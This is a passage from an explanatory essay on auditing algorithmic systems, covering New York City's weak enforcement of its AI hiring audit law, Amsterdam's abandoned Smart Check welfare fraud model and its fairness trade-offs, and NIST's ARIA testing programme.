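Published audits can't show whether employers improved their tools. Gerchick and colleagues found reports from both 2023 and 2024 in only 13 cases. Without version numbers, they could not tell whether a ratio differed because the tool had changed or because the applicants were different. Some employers may have responded by using such tools less, as the headline of the Columbia News Service article suggests. This could protect applicants from a bad tool, but it could also leave them to be screened by recruiters whose decisions nobody audits.

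New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law was weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller. The city's enforcement department had examined 32 companies' audits and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the right department. Candidates who called to complain that a tool was unfair would probably have had the same trouble.

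The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It has since gained a new commissioner, more money and a research division, and WilmerHale tells companies in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) to expect more aggressive enforcement. Better enforcement should produce more audits that follow the rules, but those audits could still leave out a disabled applicant or a group of 17 women.

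### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam did much more than New York requires of employers. In 2019 its welfare department began designing Smart Check, a model to choose which applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank records and visit people's homes, and an investigation can delay payments. More than half of investigations found no wrongdoing, so the department hoped to investigate fewer people and find more of the applications with errors. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

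Officials also wanted to avoid repeating a scandal in which the Dutch authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud after using an algorithm to create risk profiles. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, describes the project. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the model itself, using the department's code and documents. Privacy law prevented the journalists from seeing individual records, so the department ran their tests and gave them the totals.

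Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and previous benefit claims. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. The developers chose a type of model whose scores people can trace to these facts. They trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, so it could learn any prejudice in how staff had judged those cases.

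#### Choosing a definition of fairness

The department compared results for people of different sexes, ages and nationalities. It had to decide which errors to compare, and the choice affected who seemed to be at a disadvantage. These are Lighthouse's figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
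| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch people by the first three measures but harder on Dutch people by the last, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. Lighthouse points out that when groups differ in how often their applications need investigation, making a model fairer by one of these measures tends to make it less fair by another.

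The department chose the second measure to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. The choice was defensible, but it understated the gap for applicants who had done nothing wrong. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but among people who needed no investigation, they were about 70% more likely.

In the first test on recent applications, which had no consequences for the applicants, people with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with Western ones, and men were 14% more likely than women. The department then tested its caseworkers for bias too, which is unusual, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

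To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. They did the reverse among cases that had not deserved investigation. This weakened the connection between nationality and suspicion, and the difference in wrongful flags almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

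The department did not try to correct other differences, and it never checked for differences between applicants with and without children. Lighthouse did, and found that among applicants who needed no investigation, the model was more likely to flag full-time parents than others. The reweighting had increased this gap, so fixing a problem for one group can make things worse for another group that nobody is checking.

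#### The objections of welfare recipients

The department's data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. Amsterdam also used a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and an ethics guide, according to *Researchworthiness*, the entry on Smart Check in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register.

Officials first presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates, in autumn 2021. In response to its comments, they used fewer facts about each applicant and dropped age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It considered the model disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

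The 3% figure doesn't show how many flags would be justified, since Smart Check also looked for applications with serious mistakes. But the council mainly questioned whether the department should score everyone to find a few, which no bias test could answer. The council had enough influence to change the model but not to stop it. Elected city councillors had little say either, because officials told them about the project only in March 2023, shortly before the planned launch.

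#### What the live pilot found

From June to August 2023, the department used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. This time, a flag could lead to an investigation with real consequences.

The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer, and it was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

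Lighthouse has a good explanation for the extra flags. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. A model trained on that data will probably overestimate how many applicants need investigation. The department could have fixed this by raising the score needed for a flag.

The reversed bias is harder to explain, and part of it may have been chance. If 160 of the 1,600 applicants were wrongly flagged, and equal numbers of men and women applied, a 22% gap would mean that 88 of those flagged were women and 72 were men. A difference of 16 people could easily be chance. The department would have needed a longer pilot to be sure, which would have meant more wrongful investigations.

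The joint investigation reports that a person also reviewed each application in the pilot, but according to Lighthouse's analysis, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. If Lighthouse is right, the department could compare the model only with caseworkers' earlier results, not with their decisions on the same applications. Either way, the pilot tested only the model's performance under real conditions, because it counted wrongful flags but did not measure how the investigations affected people's lives.

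Project staff wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with such bias. Amsterdam estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

#### Did the process work?

Supporters of the project can point out that Amsterdam tested its model before relying on it, found that it didn't work, and abandoned it. Few governments have looked this hard for problems or disclosed so much of what they found. The process also revealed that caseworkers were biased, which the department might never have learned otherwise. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, argues that ending it meant choosing to return to a biased system. Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but has repeatedly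 postponed it.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally, thinks Smart Check should never have reached real people. He told the journalists that the city had done everything advocates of responsible AI recommend, but had still continued with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". He had warned that reweighting by nationality might disadvantage migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, and that this bias would be hard to detect. He asks why the city doesn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied.

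Both sides are partly right. The pilot stopped a poor model after three months, a much better outcome than in Arkansas. But the approvals and assessments had not kept it from reaching real applicants, and the problems that ended the project emerged only in live use. The process was also badly suited to deciding whether the department should score applicants at all. The Participation Council raised that question 15 months before the pilot, when answering it would have cost much less.

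Berkers's objection doesn't defeat the case against the model, because the department had options other than Smart Check and biased caseworkers. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the existing system discriminated, but the department could have trained its caseworkers or had a second person review a sample of their flags. The wider dispute continues in the Netherlands, where in May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*.

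### Adding field tests to laboratory tests

Smart Check did well in internal tests but badly in use. In May 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme it designed to study this kind of gap. Unlike the New York audits, ARIA is voluntary.

ARIA examines each application in three ways. Model testing checks whether the application can do what its developers claim. In red teaming, testers try to make it fail. In field testing, people use it much as they would in ordinary life. NIST designed a pilot that gives language models three low-risk tasks: discussing television series without giving away the plot, planning meals for people with different dietary needs, and helping travellers find their way.

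The meal planner shows why the three parts should be used together. Model testing could check whether its recipes contain the right ingredients. A red team could try to trick it into suggesting peanuts to someone with a peanut allergy. Field testing might reveal that some users don't mention an allergy because the application doesn't ask, much as patients in the British medical trial left out important symptoms.

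A field test of the meal planner would still be a performance test, as Amsterdam's pilot was, unless NIST also followed similar people who planned meals without the planner.
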